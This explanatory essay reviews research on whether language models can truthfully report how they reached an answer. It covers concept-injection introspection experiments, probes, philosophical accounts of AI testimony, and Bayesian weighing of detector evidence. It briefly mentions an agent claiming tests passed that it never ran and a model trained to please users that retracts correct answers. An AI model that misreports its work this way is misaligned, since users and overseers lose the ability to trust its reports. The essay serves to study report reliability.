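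Singh and colleagues found that some published evidence of introspection could have this weakness. In one earlier experiment, researchers used a probe on a model's activations to sort sentences into two groups. The model then had to learn from examples which group a new sentence belonged to. But the probe had learned to detect ethical violations, so a model could succeed by judging the ethics of the sentences. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the probe's training labels to break the link with ethics, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common group.

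The shuffled labels produce an arbitrary direction in the model's activations. Because the model fails to report this direction, its success on the original task was not evidence that it can access the states it uses. The failure doesn't show that the model lacks this access, since it may never use the arbitrary direction.

The other experiment they examined asked models for something closer to a report of grounds. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models prompts that contradicted a fact the models had learned, for instance by suggesting that Rome is the capital of France. They measured how strongly the models' internal states favoured each answer, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the models to predict the level. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the learned answer and 54% for the contradicting one. Singh and colleagues trained a probe that received only the initial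 embeddings of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it scored 50% and 55%. For Gemma 3 27B, the probe outscored the model by 8 or 9 percentage points. The models may still have consulted their own states, but we can explain their scores without assuming that they did.

### Training a model on altered states

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for bypass using quantities they could read and set exactly, such as the activation of a single unit, or "neuron", in an MLP step. They fine-tuned small models, mainly Llama 3.2 1B, to report these values. On ordinary text, the reports correlated strongly with the real values. They then overwrote the value while the model was running. The reports often followed the new value for neurons in early layers close to the end of the text, with correlations of up to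 0.86, but did no better than chance for neurons in late layers at positions before the last token.

These models had learned to estimate the value from other information that goes with it. Tang and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the models on overwritten values. Their training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{overwritten}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{drift}},$$

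where the first two terms penalise wrong reports of natural and overwritten values, and the third keeps the model's ordinary predictions from changing much. This interventional training greatly improved reports of overwritten values without making reports of natural ones worse. Its advantage was larger on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali. That is where a bypass should fail, because the information a model relies on may no longer go with the state.

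The skill did not extend to neurons or layers that were not included in training. A developer might be able to use this method to teach a model to report a particular state, but there is no sign that it would make the model's other reports about itself more reliable.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report other checkable states, including the probability they had given to the next word. A reliable report of that probability would be close to an honest "I am guessing", at least about the wording. Geiping also points out that fine-tuning changes the states a model is learning to report. If the training labels describe an older version of the model, the model can match them only by inferring them from the input, which encourages the kind of bypass that Tang and colleagues found.

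### Planting a concept and asking what the model notices

Lindsey's experiments change a model's state without any such training. Morris and Plunkett called this the only design they knew of that effectively rules out causal bypassing. The text stays the same whether or not the researcher changes the state, so the model can't get the answer from the text.

To get a direction for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the concept's direction to the activations, as in steering.

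A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. This order was meant to ensure internality by excluding trials in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own earlier words. Asking the model whether it noticed anything, instead of what it was thinking about, was meant to make its answer depend on some representation of the state itself.

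Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best injection layer and strength. In one failed trial, the injected word "ocean" appeared in its denial: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

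Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking about grounds, because it asked the model whether it had meant to write a word. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as though the model had written it, and the model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey also added the "bread" direction to the activations before that point, the model was more likely to say that it had meant to write the word. This suggests that the report depended on earlier internal states and not only on the text. But the report was still false, since Lindsey had written the word, so causal grounding does not guarantee accuracy.

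### Whether models notice more than a disturbance

Detecting an injection is easier than identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect 4% to 54% of injections but named the right concept in 1% to 14% of trials. Llama claimed to detect 4% to 32% and named the right concept in 1% to 13%. Neither model claimed to detect anything in trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

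Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. The injection itself can explain the occasional correct names, because it makes a model more likely to write the word for that concept.

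The controls also show how easily an injection can produce false reports. At one setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. The evidence for real detection comes from the other layers, where it claimed injections of its own more often than it made any of the other claims.

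Singh and colleagues tested whether models can at least tell an internal disturbance from an unusual prompt. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected injections in the original test, often reported an injection in these trials. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed close to chance and usually chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

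In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that detecting an internal disturbance is introspection if the report depends on it in the right way. Their test keeps the text fixed and injects a concept at one of ten positions. The model has to name the position or answer "none", and only its first word counts. Average accuracy was 54% for Qwen3-4B, 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 66% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 10% for guessing. These rates are higher than they would be for typical concepts, because the test used the 300 concepts that were easiest to locate in an earlier round. False alarms depended on the format. When digits labelled the positions in a shuffled order, Llama named a position in 87% of trials without an injection.

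Zou and colleagues then traced how the model produced its answer. In the middle layers, 32 attention heads influenced whether the model reported a change. In a later layer, one or two heads influenced which position it named, and redirecting their attention to another position often changed the answer to that position. Suppressing the middle-layer heads made the model answer "none" more often, even when the later heads had information about the position. A model may therefore hold information about a change even when it reports none.

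This is good evidence that the reports depend on internal states, but the task may be easy. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on the open model OLMo 3 32B, with injections into one of nine sentences. The model named the right sentence 89.6% of the time at one injection layer and 37.7% at another. At the better layer, a linear probe was right 99.1% of the time. The probe also beat chance on the untrained network, which could not have learned to inspect itself. The state behind an ordinary answer may leave a much fainter trace than an injection, which is easy to detect.

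The two sides disagree mainly about what to call introspection. Both would accept that some models can report, unreliably, that something is different inside them. Someone who asks how a model knows where Obama was born needs more specific information about whether the answer came from a document, from training or from a guess. Training may close some of this gap. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which light fine-tuning raised detection of injections to 95.5% and correct naming to 71.2% on concepts not used in the training. However, that study tested models on injections, which are absent when a model gives an ordinary answer.

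### Reports of where an answer came from

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of such a report in *Context or Knowledge*. They gave four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?". They then asked each model whether its answer had come from the document ("context") or from its own knowledge ("knowledge"). When the document gave Tokyo as the capital of France, the models typically answered "Tokyo" and reported "context". When the document was about snow, they answered "Paris" and reported "knowledge".

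A model could produce the right report by rereading the document and checking whether it contains the answer. To test this, the researchers changed the document after the model had answered. A model keeps numbers, called keys and values, for each token it has processed, and later tokens use them through attention. The researchers replaced the keys and values for the document and kept those for the question and answer. This never changed the report in the main experiment.

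They then copied in the numbers for the question and answer from a run with a different document. The wording of the question and answer was identical in both runs, and the document in the receiving run was unchanged. Every report matched the run that the numbers came from. The models were evidently using a trace left over from answering.

The 100% figure measures how the report responds to the change, not how often reports are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues included only runs that began with the expected answer and report. These made up 92% to 100% of runs in most conditions, and 81% to 82% for one model when the document was irrelevant.

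It is also unclear what the trace records. If the document correctly says that the capital of France is Paris, the models report "context", although they would have answered "Paris" without it. The trace may show that a supporting document was available, that the model used it, or some of both. A user who takes "I got this from your document" to mean "I would not have said this without your document" could be wrong.

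Reports of seeing are less dependable. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) adapted concept injection to six vision-language models. The researchers showed each model an image, sometimes injected a concept, and asked what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was. Only Gemma 3 27B named injected concepts clearly more often when asked about thoughts than when not asked. In 35% of trials with a blank grey image, it correctly reported the concept as a thought and not as something it saw.

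In 23% of trials, the model reported the injected concept as something in the image, and doubling the injection strength raised this to 51%. When the image showed an unrelated object, correct reports of the thought fell to 3%. Injecting a concept at the positions of the visual tokens could make the model describe pizzas in a photograph of zebras. The opposite error also occurred. With one wording of the prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of images when nothing had been injected, for example "temptation" for an apple.

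So a model's claim that it can see an image may depend on a real internal state and still be wrong, because a state like the one an image would produce can arise without the image. The injections are artificial, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues do not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. But if some mirages do involve such an internal state, asking the model whether it can see a missing X-ray would not expose them.

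### Shared causes of a report and a choice

A model can also report the reasons for a decision, such as saying it chose a washing machine mainly because it was quiet. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for an internal sign that such a report is faithful. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences about five features, such as noise and price. During training, they never told the model these preferences or asked it to describe them. They then inferred the model's preferences from its choices and compared them with the ones it reported.

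A model can make good decisions without describing them accurately. Early in training, the choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but the reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

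Atkinson and colleagues suspected that in the later model, the same internal components produced both the choice and the report. To test this, they trained 32 pairs of adapters (small sets of added weights) on new characters, building one adapter in each pair on the early version of the model and the other on the late version. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two lists of scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the patterns are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

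The similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. A developer could in principle use this measure to assess reports that nobody can check against behaviour. So far the evidence is only a difference between averages in a narrow task, and the researchers chose pairs in which one adapter was clearly faithful and the other clearly was not. Measuring the similarity also requires access to the model's weights.

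### Changing the grounds and asking again

A user without such access can still change the information available to the model, ask the question again, and check whether the reported grounds change too.

| Report | What to change | Sign that the report adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "I can see it in the X-ray" | Remove the X-ray, or swap it for another patient's, without saying so | The model still says it can see the same finding |
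| "Your document says so" | Delete or alter the relevant sentence | The model still credits the document |
| "I recall this" | Ask the same question about an invented person | The model also recalls facts about the invented person |
| "I am guessing" | Supply a document that contains the answer | The model still says it is guessing |

The change has to come before the model answers, preferably in a new conversation. Afendulev and colleagues' results suggest that replacing a document after the answer would not change the report, even if the report was sound. Several runs with different wording also help, because the reports in many of these experiments changed with the prompt. If an agent says it ran the tests, the tool log is better evidence than the agent's answer to any further question.

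A report that stays the same whatever the user changes only restates the claim, but one that changes as it should gives the user some information about how the model reached this answer. This is most useful when the answer looks the same either way. For example, "Paris" needs different checks depending on whether it came from a document the user trusts or from the model's memory.

This test can't rule out causal bypass, because changing the input also changes everything that goes with it. A model might write "I can see" whenever the input contains any image, whether or not it uses the image. Swapping in another patient's X-ray catches some of these cases. A report that depends on a correlate can still be useful in situations like the ones the user tested, but it may fail in unfamiliar ones.

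Even a faithful report describes only how the model arrived at a claim, so a model that has wrongly learned to connect Obama with Chicago can accurately say it recalls that he was born there.

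## Whether to treat the system as a speaker, an instrument or a record

Someone who asks a model how it knows something treats it as a speaker, which holds beliefs and can give grounds for them. One could also treat it as an instrument, like a thermometer, or as a record of what other people wrote. An observer who could read the model's internal states would look for something different in each case. A speaker's states would include the beliefs behind its assertions, so reading them could show whether it was sincere. An instrument's states are part of its mechanism, so the observer would want to know how often the same reading has accompanied a true answer. A record's states are a compressed copy of its sources, so the observer would want to know who those sources were and how they knew.

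### Why many philosophers think only people can testify

In philosophy, testimony means telling somebody something, in court or anywhere else. Most theories hold that only persons can testify. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) finds that this view assumes a testifier must intend to tell the hearer something, be open to blame for getting it wrong, and be something people can trust.

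The first assumption fits some human cases poorly. Readers learn things from Sylvia Plath's diaries, although she did not write them for the public. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey therefore also counts a communication as testimony if the hearer reasonably takes it as conveying information. She separately requires the source to be a person, which excludes chatbots even though their output would seem to meet the first condition.

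The philosopher Sanford Goldberg relies on the second assumption. He says that when a computer gives out false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program, not the computer. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) discusses his account of instrument-based belief, which builds on this. If Tom believes something on Ana's word, Ana's thinking is in effect part of the process that produced his belief, so her carelessness counts against his belief. Goldberg limits this to processes that can be assessed for rationality and responsibility. That excludes trees and thermometers, which can't be careless, although Tom can still learn the temperature from a thermometer.

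The third assumption comes from Annette Baier's work on trust. Someone who trusts a person can be betrayed, whereas relying on a bridge or a clock can lead only to disappointment.

All three assumptions concern the relationship between speaker and hearer. Elizabeth Fricker, who defends the standard view, accepts that a hearer can gain knowledge without that relationship. She calls automated airport announcements "fake testimony", but a traveller who finds out that the voice is automated has as good a basis for believing it as before, because the announcement relays what is known. Freiman and Miller ask who knows it. Someone at the airline presumably knows the departure time, but when a language model has just composed a sentence, there may be nobody who knows it to be true.

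### AI-testimony

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that beliefs people get from chatbots fit neither existing category. Theories of instrument-based belief deal with signs and indicators, such as the height of a column of mercury, and have little to say about sentences. Theories of testimony deal with sentences but assume a human source. Freiman at first proposed a third category, "technology-based belief", and in 2024 the more specific "AI-testimony". It has three conditions:

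1. The output states a proposition, or the hearer can infer one from it.
2. An AI system generated the output, and an algorithm delivered it without another human's direct involvement.
3. The hearer experiences it much as they would experience the same thing from a person.

A phone that reads out a text message from someone's brother fails the second condition, because the brother wrote the message. A defibrillator's recorded voice also fails it. An assistant that looks up how many vaccine doses doctors have given and reports the number can meet all three conditions. Freiman assigns responsibility for errors to the people and institutions behind the system, but leaves open how they should share it.

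This describes a familiar experience without treating chatbots as persons, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to believe. On Freiman's definition, a hearer gains knowledge by AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the proposition is true. A mirage that happens to name the right disease would meet this definition, even though the model only guessed. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, similarly objects that the earlier category came without any substantive account of when such beliefs are justified.

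### Taking an answer at face value

Iizuka suggests that the important difference is how the hearer uses an answer. A hearer who takes the answer at face value regards the source as a testifier, while one who treats it as a sign and infers something else from it regards the source as an instrument. A hearer can take either attitude towards a person or a machine.

Iizuka gives the example of a man who sees all colours inverted and says that the clear sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied him for a while can conclude that the sky is blue. ChatGPT's translations of philosophical terms into Japanese are a more practical case. It often chose the wrong word for "reliabilism", a theory of knowledge, but someone who knew its usual mistakes could work out the right one.

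A researcher needs an instrument to be stable, meaning that its output varies with the world in a constant way, but it doesn't have to be right. The owner of a clock that is always ten minutes fast can work out the time from it, but she couldn't if it were sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. This also answers an objection to Ernest Sosa, who treats testimony as a kind of instrument reading and bases both on reliability. Freiman and Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate, since even standard time is a weighted average of atomic clocks that disagree slightly. But as Iizuka says, someone who glances at a clock only comes to believe that it is about five to two.

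A doctor could not learn from experience with a model how to correct its description of a missing X-ray, because the description does not vary with the patient's lungs.

A hearer who takes answers at face value can still choose which ones to accept. Suppose a model's answers are true with probability $a$, and the user correctly recognises both true and false answers with probability $b$. Iizuka shows that the chance that an accepted answer is true is

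$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}.$$

If a model is right 60% of the time and a user judges its answers correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the answers the user accepts are true. If the user can't tell true answers from false ones, $b$ is 0.5 and the figure is 60%, the same as for the model alone. Iizuka warns that nobody knows whether the cues people use to catch each other's falsehoods also work on AI systems. A probe could in principle filter the answers instead, but the probes researchers have tested would help little with errors that come from learned associations.

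### Assertions that nobody stands behind

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on an online forum, reaches the same conclusion as the standard view on more practical grounds. People who assert something risk some of their reputation. Others can keep track of whether they were right, ask them follow-up questions, and trace the claim back to the original witness. In the essay's example, Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, so David thinks people should ostracise her. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has one witness rather than two. The essay argues that model text hides this kind of dependence because it consists of unsourced summaries of what people generally say.

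The essay is mainly about people who publish model text as though someone had written it, so not all of it applies to a user who knows that the answer comes from a model. The point about reputation is only partly convincing, because models do build track records. Iizuka notes that a great many people can use the same system and share what they learn about its quirks, which would be impossible with a single human speaker.

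One reader's reply to the essay makes a more useful distinction. If a post contains a number that disproves a well-known conjecture in arithmetic, and anyone can verify it, it doesn't matter whether a model wrote the post. But interviews with Vietnam veterans about what they saw lose their value if readers find out that a model generated them. A model's proof is like the number, while its description of an X-ray is like the interviews, because the description is worth something only if the model had the X-ray.

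### Libraries and librarians

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues describe language models as a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press. Such a technology passes on what people know and has no beliefs of its own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view bibliotechnism in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, where they first defend it and then raise a problem for it.

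If models are like libraries, their words have only derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the name refers to the poet, and it still does in a photocopy of the page, even if the page blew into a faulty copier by accident. Unlike photocopiers, models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald address this difference with the example of a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names. Given the line about Shakespeare, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it has a meaning because its words and structure come from people who used them meaningfully. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models do something similar in a far more complex way, by preserving the intelligibility of the text they learned from.

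Anyone who hopes to trust a model because its sources were good should worry that it can recombine true sentences into a false one that no author wrote. By contrast, when a library book contains a falsehood, an author or printer put it there.

Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem about new names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The facts point to Robespierre. The training text presumably never uses that name for him, so the name can't have inherited its reference from that text. A defender of the library view could look for human intentions elsewhere, such as in the developers, the people who rated the model's answers, the user or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald find the reader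 the most promising of these. But a reader could also find meaning in marks left in sand by the wind, even though those marks mean nothing.

A simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should count such cases as some evidence that models have these states. They don't claim to have settled the question, and they add that rabbits and perhaps fish have beliefs too. Even if the model did intend "Marion Starlight" to mean Robespierre, it could still be badly informed, so the intention would be no reason to believe what it wrote about him.

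### Evidence that evidence exists

An answer from a record can still be evidence. In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn imagine AlphaPot, an AI system that reconstructs broken pottery. It has learned from scans of a very large number of pots, and it accurately completes broken ones whose original shape researchers know. An archaeologist gives it a pot with missing pieces that nobody has found. The reconstruction might be only a hypothesis, which still needs evidence, or it might itself be evidence of what the pot looked like.

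Khosrowi and Finn, drawing on Wendy Parker's work on computer simulations, argue that a system's output is at least higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence for a claim exists. An archaeologist who has never seen the training pots, or couldn't interpret them, can learn from the reconstruction that those pots support a particular shape. Similarly, a user can infer from the answer "Honolulu" that the model's training text probably supports that answer. The strength of this evidence depends on how accurately the model passes on what it learned and on how good the text was.

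More tentatively, Khosrowi and Finn suggest that such systems can produce new, "synthetic" evidence. A climate simulation works out the consequences of equations that scientists already accept, whereas AlphaPot would find regularities in pottery that no expert has described. To the objection that these regularities were already in the training data, they reply that on some philosophical accounts a pattern comes into existence only when something picks it out and represents it. They limit this argument, for now, to uses in history and archaeology.

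Whichever account of patterns is right, AlphaPot receives a scan of the broken pot, without which it could only produce a typical pot. A system that reads an attached X-ray could similarly provide new evidence about a patient if developers had tested it well on patients with known diagnoses. Without an X-ray, its output isn't even higher-order evidence about this patient.

### Informants, sources and the inconsistency critique

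The philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker distinguish an informant from a mere source of information. An informant is an agent who conveys information, while a mere source is a state of affairs from which an inquirer can work something out. People check whether a thermometer is accurate, but with an informant they also ask whether the agent is sincere and in a position to know.

The same person can be a source or an informant. In a possibly untrue anecdote that Iizuka retells, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend stocks shortly before the Great Depression. Kennedy treated the boy as a source rather than an informant when he took the recommendation as a sign that prices would soon fall and sold his shares.

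In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) argues that people switch between these attitudes towards AI systems without a good reason. They usually treat a chatbot as an informant about history or science. They argue with it, accept its corrections and get annoyed when it is evasive. But if it says "I find this problem interesting", they reply that it is only repeating patterns from its training, which is equally true of what it says about the Battle of Hastings. People also tend to believe a model that denies having feelings and dismiss one that claims to have them, although training shapes both statements. Petruzella takes no position on whether models have morally relevant inner states. He asks only that people evaluate such statements by the same procedures as other testimony.

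People can check a model's factual claims, such as the date of a battle. Historians studied documents and wrote about the battle, the model learned from what they wrote, and a user can look up the date. But the text that models learn from describes human feelings, so it can't be a source of knowledge about a model's own feelings, and there is nowhere to look up the answer.

Petruzella accepts that this difference is real and may justify treating the two kinds of claim somewhat differently, but he argues against ignoring inner-state claims altogether. He points out that people believe each other's reports of pain without tracing them to an external source. Researchers might also be able to check a model's reports indirectly, by testing whether they stay consistent, fit its behaviour and match its internal representations. If sceptics would reject any such evidence, they should admit that nothing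 could change their minds. Some would say that humans deserve the benefit of the doubt because they share a biology. Petruzella replies that biology stands in for other features, since people are less confident that insects are conscious than that mammals are. He thinks sceptics should say which features matter.

These answers rebut the refusal to consider the claims at all, but they do not show that the claims deserve as much belief as checkable ones. Petruzella himself says that how much belief they deserve is a separate question. He suspects that people take "I'm uncertain" seriously because it is useful, and dismiss claims about experience because accepting them would create moral obligations. A better reason for part of that difference is that only some claims about inner states can currently be checked. Researchers can swap the internal trace of an answer and see whether the claim "I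 got this from your document" changes, but there is no agreed test for "I experience this as meaningful".

Consistency also doesn't require treating everything a system says the same way. The researcher in Iizuka's example can believe the man with inverted colours about what he had for breakfast and reinterpret what he says about the sky. This is consistent because she has a reason to treat the two reports differently.

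### Someone who has only read about it

A person who reports something she has read about but never seen is a good test of these views, because she is clearly a speaker. Suppose Ana, who has never been to Hawaii, reads in a biography that Obama was born in Honolulu and tells a friend. On the standard view, this is ordinary testimony. She believes what she says, means to say it, and is responsible if she misread the page.

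Her claim is still only as reliable as the biography and her memory of it. If her friend could examine her beliefs directly, he would learn that she was sincere, which he probably never doubted, but not whether the biography was right. If he knows that she remembers places well but mixes up dates, he might trust her about the city and check the year. He might also ask which book she read. He would then be treating her as a speaker, an instrument and a record, and these do not conflict. Ana can often name the book, but training changes a model's weights without leaving a list of where each fact came from.

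Now suppose Ana says that a patient has pneumonia, but has read only the question "Does this X-ray show pneumonia?". She is guessing, even if she firmly believes her answer. Likewise, proving that a language model is a speaker with genuine beliefs would not make its mirages any more reliable.

The views do give different advice in some situations.

| Situation | Speaker | Instrument | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
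| A truth probe disagrees with the answer | Suspect that the model is insincere | Follow whichever has been right more often in similar cases | Look for disagreement among the sources |
| The model makes the same kind of mistake regularly | Stop believing it on that subject | Correct for the mistake | Find out whether the sources make it too |
| Two models agree | Count them as two witnesses | Measure how often they are wrong together | Count one witness if both learned from the same text |
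| The model withdraws an answer when challenged | Treat this as a correction | Measure whether it withdraws false answers more often than true ones | Ask whether the challenge contained new information |

For a factual claim, the instrument column is usually the safest because it relies on past results, not on a theory of what the model is. It is less useful when no one has tested the model on similar claims, and the sources then matter more. The speaker column is most useful when the model's sincerity is in doubt because it may be telling a user what the user wants to hear. Even then, the column applies only if the model has states enough like beliefs that its answer could differ from them.

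*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 Virginia Tech thesis, recommends using the speaker view as scientists use analogies, by reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers without claiming that they are. It criticises proposals like Freiman's for doing little to answer practical questions, such as which AI "pseudoexpert" to rely on. The analogy needs checking wherever models and people may differ. When Ana says "You're right, I was mistaken", she has probably reconsidered, but a model trained to please its users may write the same words after giving a correct answer.

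On all three views, the system's internal states can't support a claim about what the missing X-ray shows. A speaker who hasn't seen the X-ray can't know what it shows, an instrument without input from the patient can't measure anything, and a record made before the scan contains no entry for it. The same is true of an agent that reports that tests passed when it never ran them.

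## Weighing the evidence for a single claim

An instrument's past results can show how much one new reading should change an observer's confidence in a claim. The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 75% probability has odds of 3 to 1, or just 3. After a new piece of evidence $E$, Bayes' theorem gives

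$$\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(F\mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid F)},$$

where $T$ means that the claim is true and $F$ that it is false. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a detector passes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The ratio is 4, so a pass raises the odds to 4 and the probability to 80%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

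### What a reading adds to the answer

Someone who reads a model's internal states has usually seen its answer $A$ already. The starting odds should therefore include the answer, and the ratio for the reading $R$ should compare only cases with that answer:

$$\frac{P(T\mid A,R)}{P(F\mid A,R)} = \frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(F\mid A)} \times \frac{P(R\mid A,T)}{P(R\mid A,F)}.$$

Suppose a model writes that Obama was born in Honolulu, and a tool finds "Honolulu" in its activations just before it writes the word. The tool would probably have found the word whether the claim was right or wrong, since the model was about to write it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the observer has learned almost nothing about where Obama was born.

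Probes can do better than this, but signals that are easier to get can outperform them. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with the probabilities that seven small open models gave to their own answers to 500 trivia questions. In every model with at least 410 million parameters, the answer's probability detected errors better than the probe did. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the probe. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 open models and found that common truth probes sometimes did worse than asking the model.

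A weaker signal can still add information to a stronger one. Researchers can test this by taking answers with similar probabilities and checking whether the probe separates the right ones from the wrong ones. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) gives a reason to expect that looking beyond the text sometimes helps. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers from instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, the model had also given substantial probability to the correct answer. The text alone doesn't show this, but a user who knew that the model had a second candidate still wouldn't know which one was right.

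### A stored fact

Suppose someone asks Llama 3 8B for a person's date of birth and runs a detector on its activations. The answer counts below come from Cheang and colleagues. The pass rates are assumptions meant to represent a detector that catches most unassociated errors but few associated ones.

| Type of answer | Number | Assumed pass rate | Number passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 85% | 2,980 |
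| Associated error | 1,406 | 75% | 1,055 |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 | 15% | 1,107 |
| Total | 12,293 | | 5,142 |

Before the detector runs, 28.5% of the answers are correct, so the odds are 3,506 to 8,787, or about 0.40. The detector passes 85% of the correct answers and 24.6% of all errors, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. If the detector passes an answer, the odds that it is correct rise to 1.38, a probability of 58%. Dividing the 2,980 correct answers that passed by the 5,142 answers that passed gives the same result. If the detector rejects the answer, the probability falls to 7%.

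The same detector is less informative for answers about famous people. For the most popular subjects, 52% of the answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. A pass raises the probability that an answer is correct from 52% to 74%, with a likelihood ratio of 2.6 instead of 3.5. About two thirds of the errors that remain are associated ones, which the detector barely catches. For the least popular subjects the likelihood ratio is 5.4, but only 5% of the answers were correct, so an answer that passes has only a 22% chance of being correct.

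These results depend more on some assumptions than others. If the detector passed 60% of the associated errors instead of 75%, the figure for popular subjects would rise only from 74% to 77%. If it passed 30% of the unassociated errors instead of 15%, the overall figure would fall from 58% to 48%. The 15% may be optimistic for a detector that has to handle both kinds of error. AUROC fell from about 0.9 with unassociated errors alone to about 0.8 when Cheang and colleagues mixed the two kinds.

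A newer model would start from a higher share of correct answers, but the detector might add less. If a model were right 90% of the time, with 8% associated errors and 2% unassociated ones, and the pass rates stayed the same, a pass would raise the probability that an answer is correct only from 90% to 92%.

### A missing X-ray

For a present-particular claim without perceptual access, the ratio is exactly 1. Take again the 100 patients who all ask the same question about an X-ray they forgot to attach, 30 of whom have pneumonia. If the model answers "yes" 80% of the time, it will on average say "yes" to 24 of the 30 sick patients and 56 of the 70 healthy ones. Of the 80 patients who get this answer, 24 are sick, which is 30% again. In odds,

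$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.8}{0.8} = \frac{0.3}{0.7}.$$

Reading the model's internal states doesn't help an observer tell whether a patient has pneumonia, because nothing that shapes those states differs between sick and healthy patients. A strong signal for "pneumonia", high confidence, or a state that resembles the effect of an image is equally likely whether the patient is sick or healthy. The observer can rely only on the base rate, the share of similar patients who have the disease.

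A model that sees only the question's text can't separate the sick from the healthy among patients who wrote the same words, but the words themselves can be evidence. People with pneumonia are more likely to mention a fever and a cough, and if half of the patients who write that have the disease, their base rate is 50% instead of 30%. Such clues can be powerful enough that a text-only model beat radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark. Anyone who reads the question has the same clue, but a patient may not know what it implies, and the model's answer can then be informative about the base rate.

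The base rate should come from medical records, not from how often the model diagnoses pneumonia, because Asadi and colleagues found that diagnoses made when the image is missing lean towards disease.

If the X-ray does arrive, the ratio can be well above 1. Suppose tests on patients with known diagnoses show that the system answers "yes" for 90% of those with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. The ratio is then 4.5, and a "yes" raises the probability from 30% to 66%. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a system may be ignoring its images if its overall distribution of answers to a type of question hardly changes when the images are removed.

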